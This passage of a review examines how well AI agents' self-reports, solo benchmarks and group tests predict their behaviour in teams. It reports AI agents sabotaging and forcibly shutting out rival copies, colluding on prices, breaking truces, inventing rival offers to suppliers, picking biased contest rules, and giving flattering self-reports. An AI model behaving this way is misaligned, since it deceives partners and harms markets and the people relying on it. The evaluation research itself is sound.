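Models almost never changed their answer to match the user's after questions about independent judgement, but they did so 43% of the time after questions about deferring when unsure, and 55% of the time with no questionnaire in the conversation. Their questionnaire answers were fairly stable between the two versions of the experiment, with a correlation of .59, but the correlation for their behaviour was −.02. The agreement between answers and behaviour in the shared conversation therefore came mostly from priming. For Qwen3-235B, the exception in the earlier study, that agreement fell from .72 to −.14 across all four tasks.

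Even a questionnaire that doesn't mention the task can change behaviour. After the Big Five questions, models deferred 17% of the time instead of 55%, and flipped an average of 13.2 cards instead of 8.9. A developer who gives an agent a questionnaire and then observes it in the same conversation may therefore get a misleadingly good result, so the behavioural test should be run in a new conversation.

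#### The links that survived

The honesty link mostly persisted, but three models account for much of it. In separate conversations, Claude 4.5 Haiku, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-235B had correlations between .86 and .97, while seven others had .15 or less. Kocielnik and colleagues provisionally consider honesty the clearest case of a common cause with a positive link.

The correlation for implicit bias persisted but was negative. Models endorsed unbiased sorting in the questionnaire but still gave stereotyped answers in the task. Their behaviour barely changed with the strategy or the conversation, so the negative correlation mainly reflects a fixed mismatch between questionnaire answers and behaviour. The researchers suggest that safety training changed what models report about bias more than it changed the associations themselves. A developer who took the questionnaire answers at face value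 would predict the wrong behaviour.

Even if a model's questionnaire answers predict its behaviour in a separate conversation, that is weaker evidence than predicting its behaviour in deployment. Both conversations used the same system prompt, which could have influenced the answers and the behaviour. The tasks were also short and involved no tools or colleagues. The researchers also tried 30 character descriptions in place of the varied settings. These made the models' answers more stable but did not restore the link between answers and behaviour in any model where it had collapsed.

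The advantage of specific questions is well supported only for changes within a model, not for choosing between models. In the shared conversation, the coefficients for differences between models ranged from −.03 to .38, and only one of the seven was significantly above zero. One broad trait did better there. Models with higher neuroticism scores took fewer risks, with a coefficient of .63, but this was one of eight combinations of trait and task, in a sample of 11 models.

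### What self-reports add to other evidence

A model's description of itself may be accurate only because AI assistants tend to behave alike. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested this by running nine behavioural evaluations on nine models, three of which they also ran with step-by-step reasoning. Each model predicted how often it would behave in a certain way under different conditions. In the sycophancy test, for example, it predicted how often it would abandon a correct answer under pressure in each academic subject. The researchers compared these predictions with several alternatives.

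| Source of the forecast | Average correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|
| Self-report from a description of the situation | .04 |
| Same question about AI agents in general | .16 |
| Self-report after seeing the exact test items | .24 |
| Same items, asked about AI agents in general | .28 |
| The model's behaviour in newly generated scenarios | .14 |
| Other models' average behaviour on the test | .53 |

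Asking a model about AI agents in general predicted its behaviour at least as well as asking it about itself. After the researchers controlled for other models' behaviour, the simple self-report had a correlation of only .04 with the remaining variation, with an interval from −.06 to .14. Showing the model the exact items raised the correlation to .12, a small but detectable gain. Self-reports were also flattering. On tests where a high rate is harmful, the simple self-report put the rate 15 percentage points lower than the same question about AI agents in general.

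The newest models in the study, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, showed no detectable improvement in simple self-report on the four tests that allowed a comparison, though the interval was too wide to rule out a small improvement.

Other models' behaviour is a strong predictor here because it shows which conditions are difficult for most models. It is much less useful for distinguishing between candidates. On one test of whether customer service agents follow company policy, its correlation with the target model's behaviour was −.09.

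Blandfort and Pawar generated new scenarios meant to resemble the real evaluation and observed how the model behaved in them. This method cost more than any other and, on average, predicted behaviour less well than asking the model about the exact items. It did much better on tests of agents that might blackmail someone or leak information, where the correlation was .56, compared with .19 for self-report. Observing behaviour is therefore an advantage only if the test scenario is close enough to the situation it is meant to predict.

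A model's answers to questions may not predict how it treats a partner either. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated models' preferences from their answers, then used those estimates to predict choices in the final round of several games, when the models had no later moves to plan for. Predictions of the model's own payoff were the most consistently wrong. Errors in predicting the partner's payoff varied in size by game and model.

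For the purchasing team, asking an agent about reporting a late delivery to the manager is a better start than giving it a personality scale. A developer would learn more, though, by simulating a late delivery and seeing what the agent reports. That test needs only the agent and a simulated manager, so a group evaluation would have to improve on both the test and the questionnaire.

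## How AI agents behave alone and in groups

A group evaluation can improve a forecast only if it measures something that cheaper tests miss. Researchers have looked for this by running the same models alone and in groups. The results usually differ, sometimes greatly, but partly for reasons that have little to do with how the agents interact.

### What one model adds to a team

Feng, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional RL*, measured how much a model helps a team of models. They scored the team on a set of questions, then removed one model and scored the rest. If v is the score, then

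contribution of model i = v(whole team) − v(team without i)

This leave-one-out contribution is positive if the model helps, near zero if the others can do its work, and negative if they do better without it.

It covers only the case in which everyone else is already on the team. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing a group's gains among its members, covers every case. Imagine assembling the team one model at a time and noting how much the score rises when model i joins. The Shapley value is the average rise over all possible orders:

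Shapley value of i = sum over S of [|S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of models, S is any group of models without i, and |S| is the number of models in S. The fraction is the share of all possible joining orders in which the models in S, and no others, join before i.

Suppose models A and B each answer 70% of the questions correctly when working alone, and mostly get the same ones right. Model C answers only 40% correctly, but these include questions that A and B both miss. A and B together score 72%, either of them paired with C scores 80%, and all three together score 82%.

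| Model | Score alone | Leave-one-out contribution | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 2 | 31 |
| B | 70 | 2 | 31 |
| C | 40 | 10 | 20 |

C joins first in two of the six possible orders and adds 40 points. In the other four it adds 10, so its average is 20. A adds 70 points when it joins first, 40 when only C is there, and 2 in the remaining three orders, for an average of 31. C therefore has the largest leave-one-out contribution and the smallest Shapley value.

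The developer in the purchasing example needs the leave-one-out figure, because the rest of the team is already in place. A vendor who doesn't know which teams will use a model might prefer the Shapley value. That value depends partly on the model's solo score, because it is an average that includes the orders in which the model joins first.

Feng and colleagues chose the leave-one-out figure mainly because it requires fewer scores. For a team of eight models, it requires nine, while an exact Shapley value requires one for each of the 256 possible subsets. They compared the two measures on a pool of four small models. The correlation was .66, but the rank correlation was only .42, so the choice of measure could change which model looks most useful.

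### Solo scores and contributions

The main experiment used five pools of three to eight models. One pool contained GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8. The other four contained, respectively, large open models, medium-sized open models, small specialists and a varied set of research models. Feng and colleagues tested the pools on 12 datasets, from science questions to programming, using 12 methods of combining models. The methods fall into three families. Routing methods send each question, or part of it, to one model. Agentic methods, such as debate, have models exchange text. The third family trains the models, or a component that merges their answers.

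Across five pools and three families, solo scores had no statistically significant relation to contributions in 12 of the 15 settings. In the other three, the correlations were no larger than .29, and none of those settings involved the pools of capable general-purpose models, which companies are most likely to use. Feng and colleagues conclude that solo benchmarks are often a poor guide to a model's value in a team.

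The design could produce low correlations even if better models do make better teammates. Each data point is one model on one dataset with one method, so up to 144 points can come from only three models. The correlation also mixes differences between models with differences between datasets. Solo scores are high on easy datasets, where a model can add little, and low on hard ones, where there is more to gain. This lowers the correlation even if the better model contributes more on every dataset, and developers need to compare models on the same dataset.

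The models within a pool are also fairly similar, so their scores span a narrower range, as those of hired job candidates do compared with all applicants. If solo scores correlated .60 with contributions across all models, but scores within a pool spread only 40% as widely, the correlation within the pool would be about .29.

Redundancy has a similar effect. Two excellent models with the same strengths can each have a contribution near zero, as A and B almost do in the example, because the group loses little when only one of them is removed. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this, and found that leave-one-out contributions were usually lower than Shapley values. The low figure is correct for a company that already has one such model, since a second would add little, but it doesn't mean that the model works badly with others.

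Finally, a contribution is the difference between two scores, and both contain error. On one dataset of 99 questions, a team that scores 80% has a standard error of about 4 points. Giving both versions of the team the same questions cancels part of the error, but if their results on individual questions correlate at .70, the difference still has a standard error of about 3 points. Many contributions may be no larger than that. If only a quarter of the variance in measured contributions were real, a true correlation of .50 would appear as .25.

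The same paper has evidence that solo skill does matter. Feng and colleagues trained a mid-sized open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, to answer questions correctly on its own, then put it in a team with three larger models. They tested the team on eight tasks with three ways of combining answers, for a total of 24 cases. One training method improved the team's score in 19 cases and another in 21. In one exception, a multilingual test, training raised the model's solo score by 6.2 points but lowered the team's by 3.6. When the researchers rewarded the model for the team's result instead, the team's score improved in all 24 cases.

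The study is good evidence that companies choosing among a few strong models can't tell from solo scores which one will add most to a group. It is weaker evidence that this is because of how the models interact. The correlations between solo scores and contribution to the group were as low with routing as with any other setup, even though a routed model may never receive another model's output.

### Why pairs do worse than one model

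Mazes allow a more direct comparison, because one agent or two can solve the same maze. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 models on six-by-six mazes. In the first condition, a model saw the whole maze. In the second, it received two copies of the map, each with about half the squares hidden, and had to combine them. In the third, two copies of the model each received one partial map and had to agree on every move through conversation.

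About half the models solved the full maze almost perfectly. About a third scored lower when combining two partial maps, and nearly all scored lower when working with a copy of themselves. This second drop was especially large for some small models trained to imitate bigger ones. Solo skill was still a rough guide to performance in pairs, since larger models and those that reason at length tended to do better, but Grok 3 did worse than the smaller Grok 3 mini.

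Many failures were misunderstandings. In one conversation, an agent gave coordinates as row, then column, and its partner read them as column, then row. Neither noticed at first because the coordinates of the start and the goal were the same in either order. OpenAI's o3 usually prevented such confusion by defining a coordinate system in its opening message.

The partner and the order of speaking also changed the results. When o3 worked with the weaker GPT-4.1 mini, the pair scored .77 if o3 spoke first and .62 if it spoke second, on a scale where 1 means reaching the goal. When o3 spoke second, it partly copied its partner's vaguer style. A developer who tested o3 only as the second speaker would underestimate how much it can help.

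*The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to 11 models and 32 kinds of puzzle, including route-finding, questions about networks and family trees, and problems with constraints, such as scheduling meetings. It also separated the difficulty for a pair of combining partial information, which a single agent with both halves faces too, from the difficulty of coordinating with a partner.

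| Type of puzzle | One agent, complete information | One agent, both partial views | Two agents, one view each | Share of the gap due to coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | .748 | .699 | .426 | 85% |
| Relational | .897 | .869 | .697 | 86% |
| Constraints | .867 | .841 | .738 | 80% |

*Average scores across 11 models. In the third column of scores, both agents are copies of the same model.*

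On spatial puzzles, the total gap is .322 (.748 − .426). Combining the views accounts for .049 of it and coordination for the remaining .273. "Coordination" here means everything that changes when a second agent takes part, including misread messages, unasked questions and conversations that end too early.

Sun and colleagues traced the failures to four behaviours: agents made claims that neither partner's information supported, did not ask for missing facts, proposed answers before combining both views, and accepted proposals without checking them. Adding instructions against all four closed about 38% of the gap, give or take 14 percentage points. A pair's score therefore depends on its instructions as well as the model.

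The loss also shrank as models became more capable. The weakest models lost about half of their solo success, while GPT-5 fell only from .994 to .932. On constraint puzzles, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did slightly better in pairs than alone. Sun and colleagues measured something different from Feng and colleagues, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Sun and colleagues paired models of very different strength with their own copies and measured how much each pair lost. Feng and colleagues compared models of more similar strength and measured how much each added to a mixed team. Solo ability could easily predict which models coordinate badly without predicting which of three strong models would add most to a team.

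A weak model's score with a copy of itself was also a poor predictor of how it would do with a better partner. Two copies of GPT-4.1 nano scored .352, nano paired with Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about .73, and two copies of Sonnet scored .869. To learn what nano contributes, a developer would have to test it with many partners.

Both studies used short puzzles and only two agents at a time, so neither was a group evaluation. They are evidence that conversation with one partner reveals weaknesses that a solo test misses. A developer could run a two-agent test before paying to test larger groups.

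### Group decisions with scattered facts

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports experiments with larger groups of the company's Claude models. In one, four agents discussed a choice between two options, such as two job candidates or two properties, and then voted. The choices were hidden profiles, a type of task from psychology in which the facts everyone knows favour the wrong option, while the facts that would correct the mistake are scattered among the members. Each model took part in 400 such discussions.

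A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time, regardless of model. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 reached a correct majority about 85% of the time, but groups of the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time. If four agents each tossed a coin, at least three would pick the right option 31% of the time, so most of the groups did about as well as chance or worse.

The result is the clearest case of a group test separating models that a solo test could not, since every model scored near 100% on the solo test. But a developer would have other solo scores. Anthropic found that performance on hidden profiles rose with the models' general intelligence, so an index of many benchmarks might have predicted much of the difference.

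A related experiment tested trust without a real group. An agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and the agent could detect this only by comparing reports. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. The scouts did not react to the agent, so a developer could run the same script for every model. But this kind of test can't show whether an agent would speak up against three colleagues who agree, which matters in hidden-profile tasks.

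### Many copies working together

Groups of agents can produce more than agents working alone for reasons other than cooperation. In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents looked for security flaws in open-source software. A group of 45 that shared a forum found 266 flaws, while agents working separately found 21. But the group used about four times as much text, and roughly half of its finds lay outside the parts of the code that the separate agents were told to search. Within those parts, the two approaches found about the same number of flaws per unit of text.

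In another experiment, groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a fantasy game. All the games were poor, so the models differed in how their agents worked rather than in the quality of the result. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the code, few of which reached the final version. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 had a high acceptance rate with agents that really shared files. A developer who judged collaboration by the number of accepted changes would have mistaken agents that kept to their own files for good collaborators.

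Copies of a model also tend to make the same choice. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of the code the same name. In another experiment, agents sharing a limited system sent 2.4 million requests in one run, and the system accepted 117. Repeated solo runs could reveal that an agent usually picks the same name or sends too many requests, but they can't easily show how much damage the habit does when 30 copies share one system, or what the agents do once it causes problems.

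The researchers also had three to eight agents sell the same product, each instructed to maximise its own profit. When the agents could exchange private messages, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without private messages, they still matched one another's public prices to the penny. The explicit agreements are strong evidence of collusion, but the matching prices are weaker evidence because competing sellers with identical costs may also end up at the same price.

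### Agents with incompatible tasks

In one Anthropic experiment, three copies of a model worked on the same software, each with instructions to rewrite it in a different programming language. The copies started with no information about each other. Anthropic based the situation on behaviour it had seen in real use, and observed 120 four-hour runs per model.

Every model tested sabotaged the others' work at some stage, but the endings varied much more. A run could end with one agent forcibly shutting the others out, with all but one giving up, or with all three agreeing on a way to stop. It could also remain unsettled.

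| Model | How the runs ended |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 98% in a truce |
| Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 | Mostly settled within two hours |
| Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Mostly by force or unsettled |

A solo run of the same task could not have revealed any of this, because the agent would have had no one to fight with. Scoring only the final outcome of a group run would also miss part of the behaviour. In some runs, agents based on the Mythos models first shut the others out and later agreed to a truce. These runs would get the same score as runs in which the agents talked right away.

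Users also don't always want a truce. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which version ran fastest, and the losers gave up their assigned task. One agent looked for contest rules that seemed neutral but would favour its own language. A developer might prefer an agent that stops and asks a person, so whoever sets the criterion would have to decide whether a settlement between agents counts as success.

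All these experiments compared Claude models, usually in groups of identical copies. They don't show how the same models behave with agents from other companies, which a business is more likely to encounter in a market.

### Broken agreements between rival models

Andon Labs, a start-up in San Francisco, has tested mixed groups of AI models. In its Vending-Bench 2 simulation, an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine business for a simulated year. It negotiates with suppliers, sets prices and answers customers. In the Arena version, several models run competing machines and can email, trade with and pay one another. According to the Japanese technology site TechFeed, the agents knew that their rivals were AI systems but saw them only under human pseudonyms.

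Claude Opus 5 led the solo ranking with an average final balance of about $11,182 over five runs. In the Arena round of 24 July 2026, it came second with about $7,000, behind GPT-5.6 Sol with about $7,400 and ahead of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 with about $3,200. Competition can lower everyone's income, so the smaller balance doesn't mean Opus 5 ran its business worse than it did alone. The $400 gap between the first two is also weak evidence for ranking one above the other.

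TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, drawing on Andon Labs' account, reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces with its rivals across all the Arena runs, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi. Opus 5 also invented rival offers when bargaining with suppliers. At one point it recognised that fixing prices could break US competition law, but it later moved towards similar arrangements.

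Like Opus 5, the model Sol broke its word. In a TechCrunch account that Reece (2026) quotes, Sol persuaded its rivals to charge at least $2.15 for drinks that cost them $1.50. Once they had agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14.

On 25 July, Anthropic announced that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among the company's recent models, according to TechFeed. Both this audit result and the model's seemingly conflicting behaviour in the simulation could be true, because a model can deceive less often than its predecessors in audits and still break more agreements than GPT or Kimi in a market. The simulation also rewarded agents only for their final balance, which gave them a reason to cheat that many audit scenarios may lack.

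The count of broken truces is hard to interpret without knowing how many truces each model made. For example, if Opus 5 broke 11 of 30 truces and GPT broke both of its two, Opus 5 would have the higher count but the lower rate. A fairer comparison would divide broken truces by truces made and report separately how often each model proposed or refused one.

Some of the misconduct could also occur without a group. Opus 5 could invent a rival's offer when bargaining with a single simulated supplier, so a two-party test might catch it. Only the broken agreements required competitors, and one competitor might be enough.

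Earlier Arena results show how quickly such findings can go out of date. In May, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 joined fewer price cartels than earlier models but also made less money. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes five later runs in which only Claude Fable 5 proposed price collusion. Opus 4.8 accepted such offers, and GPT-5.5 never did. By July, a newer GPT model was proposing a price floor. Both the models and their rivals changed between rounds, so either could explain the differences in conduct.

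### Different results and better forecasts

A group score can differ from a benchmark score and still be useless for predicting behaviour at work, so these findings don't prove that developers need group evaluations. If the two scores are uncorrelated, as the results of Feng and colleagues might suggest, adding the group score increases the explained variance by the square of its validity (its correlation with behaviour at work). The increase is .16 for a validity of .40 but nothing for a validity of zero. A list of random numbers would also be uncorrelated with the benchmark, and averaging it with the benchmark score at equal weights would halve the variance that the benchmark explains.

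None of these studies tested whether group scores predict behaviour in deployment. Anthropic's experiment with incompatible tasks comes closest, because it copies a conflict that happened in real use, but nobody has checked whether models that reach a truce in it have fewer conflicts in deployment. In the hidden-profile tests, Mythos 5's groups brought out scattered facts far more often than the others did. This is new information about the model, but developers still don't know whether an agent that shares facts in a test will also tell the purchasing manager about a problem that only it has noticed.

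## Whether behaviour in one group exercise carries over to other group work

Ratings of job candidates give reason to doubt that a model will share facts in the purchasing team just because it did so in a test discussion. In the promotion assessment center that Putka and Hoffman studied, ratings of the same dimension in two different exercises correlated at only .22.

Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) ran the closest test of this question for AI agents in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*. They measured how 41 models behaved in six economic games, then had teams of the same models write scientific reports. They concluded that the game scores predict how well the teams performed on the reports, even after controlling for benchmark scores.

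### The six games

The models are all open-weight, come from 12 families and range in size from 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. In each game, two groups of five copies of one model usually played for five rounds, and the researchers repeated the game 50 times. A model's score on a game is its average choice on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Game | What each player chooses | Why cooperation is hard |
|---|---|---|
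| Weakest-Link | Effort | The lowest effort sets everyone's reward |
| Common Pool | Tokens to take from a shared pool | The tokens left over triple, and all ten players share them |
| Common Pool with sanctions | The same, then whether to pay to punish group members | Punishing costs the punisher too |
| Collective Risk | Tokens to give towards a joint target | If the players miss the target, they may lose all their savings |
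| O-Ring | Tokens to take from a shared pool to improve one's own work | One poor contribution ruins a team's output |
| Public Goods | Tokens to give to the group instead of keeping | Each giver gets back only part of the gift |

In Weakest-Link, each of the ten players earns twice the group's lowest effort, minus their own effort. If everyone chooses 10, each player earns 20 − 10 = 10. If one player instead chooses 3, that player earns 6 − 3 = 3 and the other nine each lose 4. High effort therefore makes sense only for players who can trust everyone else to choose it too. Groups of people usually drift down to an effort of about 3 or 4.

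In O-Ring, ten players draw on a pool of 200 tokens and pay 1 for each token they take. A player's quality is the number of tokens taken divided by 10. A team's output is

output = 1,000 × (share of the pool left) × (the five members' qualities multiplied together)

If both teams produce at least 50, every player receives 20. When all ten players take 6 tokens, 70% of the pool is left, each team produces about 54, and each player ends with 20 − 6 = 14. When all take 5, each team produces about 23, so everyone loses 5. When all take 10, each team produces far more than 50, and each player ends with 10.

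The best common choice is therefore 6. Taking more is wasteful, and taking less makes both teams fail. Kumar and colleagues treat a high average as overuse of a shared resource, but their regression fits one straight line to all the averages, so it can't distinguish a model that takes too little from one that takes the right amount.

High effort in Weakest-Link is also hard to interpret. Some small models chose an effort of 9.9 or more, but they also took at least 9.5 tokens from the common pool. In Collective Risk, they gave 8.7 to 9.8 tokens a round, far more than the target required. They seem to have picked large numbers whatever the rules. Several larger models took 4.1 to 5.3 tokens from the pool and gave 1.0 to 2.1 a round in Collective Risk. The scores may therefore partly measure whether a model understands the game.

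### The team reports

For the criterion, Kumar and colleagues had copies of each model analyse a dataset and write a report. Four teams of two or three agents worked in sequence: one prepared the data, one built a statistical model, one evaluated it and one wrote the report. The tasks covered animal populations, faulty sensor readings, medical biomarkers and natural resource mapping. The researchers had generated the data, so they knew the right answers. The four teams shared a budget of between $0.50 and $10, and if they used it up, the work was left unfinished.

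OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini scored each report for accuracy (whether it found the known patterns), quality (whether its methods and statistics were sound) and completeness (how many of seven sections had real content). The regression used 3,473 combinations of model and conditions, most of them run five times. It controlled for scores on three benchmarks (knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following), model size, and whether the model was a reasoning variant, which works through a problem at length before answering.

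| Game score | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest-Link, effort | +.019 | −.039 | −.096 |
| Common Pool, tokens taken | −.065 | +.651 | +.043* |
| Common Pool with sanctions, tokens taken | +.020 | −.520 | +.311 |
| Collective Risk, tokens given | +.002 | +.013 | −.023 |
| O-Ring, tokens taken | −.023 | −.162 | −.232 |
| Public Goods, tokens given to the group | −.052 | +.151 | −.268 |

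*Expected change in a report's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, when a model's game score is one standard deviation higher and everything else is equal. The interval for the figure with an asterisk includes zero.*

Only O-Ring has the same sign in all three columns. Models that made more effort in Weakest-Link wrote reports that were more accurate but less complete and of lower quality. Models that gave more to their group in Public Goods wrote less accurate and less complete reports. A developer could not use these results to look for a generally cooperative model, because the behaviour to look for depends on whether accuracy, completeness or quality matters most.

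The largest coefficients are the least believable. Taken literally, +.651 means that a model one standard deviation greedier in Common Pool writes reports whose quality is higher by almost two thirds of the whole scale. The version with sanctions has a coefficient of −.520. The two games have nearly the same rules, so models' scores on them are probably highly correlated, and regression often gives correlated predictors large coefficients of opposite sign. For a model one standard deviation higher on both, the combined effect is only +.131. Kumar and colleagues interpret the contrast as a sign of how models respond to punishment, but that interpretation depends on small differences between two similar scores.

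Higher scores on the knowledge test, one of the benchmark controls, are also oddly associated with lower quality and completeness. The researchers attribute this to the test's overlap with model size and the other predictors.

### Forty-one models and 3,473 rows

A model's game scores are the same in every row, so the regression has only 41 sets of game scores to learn from. If a model writes better reports than its scores predict, all its rows will tend to be better together. The printed equation has an error term for each row but none for each model, and therefore treats those rows as independent. This makes intervals too narrow by a factor of about

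√(1 + (m − 1)·ρ)

where m is the number of rows per model and ρ is the share of the unexplained variance that a model's rows have in common. The average m is 85. If ρ is .10, the intervals should be about three times as wide, and the link between Weakest-Link and accuracy is no longer distinguishable from zero. If ρ is .30, they should be about five times as wide. The link between O-Ring and accuracy then disappears as well, although O-Ring's links with quality and completeness remain.

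There are effectively fewer than 41 independent candidates, because models from one family share much of their training. Six Granite models account for about a quarter of the rows. Some of the most capable models have very few rows, including Gemma 4 31B with only six rows, so the results mostly describe weaker models.

#### No estimate of the gain

Kumar and colleagues report how much variance the full regression explains, but not how much it would explain without the games. They also do not test whether the regression predicts the results of models left out of the fitting.

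The full regression explains 30% of the variance in accuracy, 53% in quality and 29% in completeness. The researchers estimated the game scores and the regression together, so the report scores can influence the estimated game behaviour. A developer making a forecast would not have the reports yet. When the researchers estimated game behaviour first, the shares were 30%, 41% and 25%. The coefficients kept their signs, but three of the 18 gained or lost statistical significance. All these shares include variance explained by the benchmarks, the task and the other conditions.

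With only 41 models, some gain would appear by chance. The five model-level controls leave 35 degrees of freedom, so six columns of random numbers would explain, on average, 6/35, or about 17%, of the differences between models that the controls leave unexplained. The games need to explain more than that to show any incremental validity. The data are public, so other researchers could check this by leaving out one family at a time, as Gevers and Daelemans did with common-sense tests.

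Better controls would include each model's performance on the same science task when it works alone. None of the three benchmarks tests whether a model can use tools over many steps, and a model that handles files and code badly will write poor reports however willing it is to cooperate. The game results may be predicting how well a model uses tools.

#### Whether cooperation explains the link

The shared budget was meant to make cooperation necessary, but it rarely ran short. At the study's prices, a run with the median number of input and output tokens costs about $0.15, less than a third of the smallest budget. By the same calculation, only two of the 41 models spent more than $0.50 on an average run. Budget size had no detectable effect on any of the three scores. It is therefore hard to attribute O-Ring's coefficients to some models spending less and leaving more money for the rest of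 their group.

Kumar and colleagues also tested the effect of instructing models to consider what the other players were thinking. This made models somewhat more cooperative in the games. In the science work, it improved completeness by .023 but had no detectable effect on accuracy or quality. Models that were more cooperative in the games did not use significantly more cooperative language with their teammates. Teammates interacted mainly by reading and writing files, and rarely sent one another messages.

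The scoring adds some uncertainty. Scores from GPT-5.4-mini and a second AI judge correlated at .88 for quality and .83 for completeness, but only .59 for accuracy. Two human experts scored 50 reports, and the main judge's scores differed from theirs by an average of 0.7 to 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Random errors would mostly average out over many reports, but a judge that consistently scored one model family's writing style higher would create lasting differences between models that had nothing to do with the findings.

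A round of all six games takes about 1.5 minutes, compared with 10.4 minutes for one science run. But a stable game score takes about 20 rounds, or as long as three science runs. A developer could use that time to watch the team do the science work itself, and the study does not compare forecasts from the games with forecasts from science runs. The games would be more useful for predicting months of work in deployment, but the study tested them only against another simulation lasting a few minutes. Each team also consisted of copies of one model, and Sun and colleagues found that a weak model's results with its own copy were a poor guide to its results with a better partner.

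### New partners in the Concordia contest

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest held in late 2024 that tested agents with unfamiliar partners. Twenty-five teams submitted agents for natural-language simulations on Concordia, an open-source platform. Every agent used the same small model, Gemma 2 9B, and contestants wrote only the scaffold. The results therefore compare scaffolds, which are part of what a developer deploys, rather than models.

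The organisers separated each scenario into a substrate, meaning the setting and its rules, and a background population, meaning the co-players (the other participants). There were five substrates:

- Friends choose a pub, though one may turn out to be closed.
- Merchants haggle over the price of fruit.
- Workers decide whether to strike for higher wages.
- Two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders.
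- Contestants in a reality show play short games such as the prisoner's dilemma.

The organisers wrote some background players to be generous to everyone, some to be stubborn, and some to cooperate only with those who cooperated in return.

Each scenario ran in one of two modes. In resident mode, most participants are copies of the focal agent and a few come from the background population. This tests whether the agent's way of cooperating still works when a few outsiders, who may be selfish, are present. In visitor mode, the focal agent is in the minority and has to recognise and adapt to an existing group's customs. The developer in the purchasing example needs visitor mode, because one new model is joining a team that already has its own habits. A model could do well among its own copies and still fit badly into that team.

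#### From development to held-out scenarios

For two months, contestants could submit an agent once a day and see its score on public scenarios. The organisers then tested the final versions on 14 held-out scenarios, which used the same five substrates but changed the time, place, number of players and co-players. An agent that had learned to haggle in general should have coped with a new town and new merchants.

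On the held-out scenarios, the average agent scored .43 on a scale from the worst possible score to the best, and only five agents did significantly better than a simple baseline called the rational agent. Several contestants reported that their agents had scored much higher in development. Smith and colleagues suggest that the agents may have fitted the public scenarios too closely. However, a lower average does not necessarily mean that the agents' ranking changed.

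The final round gives better evidence on ranking because the five leading entries and the baseline played with one another instead of with the organisers' background players. The table gives their Elo ratings, which depend on results against the other entrants.

| Entry | Rating in held-out scenarios | Rating in the final |
|---|---|---|
| in2ai_megamind | 1588 | 1433 |
| fluffyagent | 1577 | 1538 |
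| SSCT_super_agent | 1566 | 1476 |
| taehun_cgcal | 1564 | 1561 |
| hgyun_loss_aversion | 1562 | 1533 |
| Rational agent (baseline) | 1477 | 1459 |

*Only the gaps within a column are comparable, because the two rounds had different entrants.*

The agent that had ranked first came last, behind the baseline, and the agent that had ranked fourth won. The rank correlation between the two rounds is −.50 across the five submitted agents, but with so few agents, almost any true correlation could have produced that figure. The five had also been very close in the first round, where the leader was only 26 points ahead of the fifth agent and would be expected to beat it 54% of the time. But in the second round the former leader finished 128 points behind the winner, and at that distance it would be expected to beat the winner only about a third of the time. Its earlier success may have depended on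 the organisers' scripted players.

The type of scenario also affected scores. Before the contest, the organisers labelled each scenario with the skills they thought it required. The average agent's expected score fell by 10 to 20 percentage points for each of these labels: persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions and discouraging antisocial behaviour. Predictions based on the skill labels, the substrate and the mode were generally more accurate than assuming that an agent would always get its average score, but they were less accurate for some agents.

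Gemma 2 9B is far weaker than current models, so the low scores are out of date. Later group tests have used much stronger models. Kumar and colleagues tested 41 models, including the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6 families, and Anthropic's 2026 experiments used Claude models up to Mythos 5. Mythos 5 did well in three of Anthropic's experiments, perhaps because it has a general disposition to cooperate, or perhaps only because it is more capable.

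### How much depends on the agent

At the promotion center Putka and Hoffman studied, the interaction between person and exercise accounted for 35% of the variance in single ratings. To get a similar breakdown for AI agents, researchers would have to run many models through many group scenarios several times each. Kumar and colleagues have suitable data from 41 models, six games and 50 repetitions, but they do not estimate how much the models' relative positions change from game to game. Two other studies estimate parts of the breakdown.

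#### Influence within a network

In *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network*, Savcisens, Dies and colleagues (2026) placed 48 agents in networks and asked each whether a medical statement, such as a claim that a certain drug treats asthma, was correct. Over ten rounds, each agent saw a summary of its neighbours' answers and could revise its own. The researchers measured an agent's influence by how far its neighbours moved in the same direction one round after it changed its belief, minus the movement expected if the network's connections had been random.

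| Agents in the network | Variance in influence that agent identity explains |
|---|---|
| One model, one role | 0.00% |
| One model, various roles | 0.81% |
| Fifteen models, random roles | 5.75% |
| Fifteen models, roles matching their training | 2.95% |

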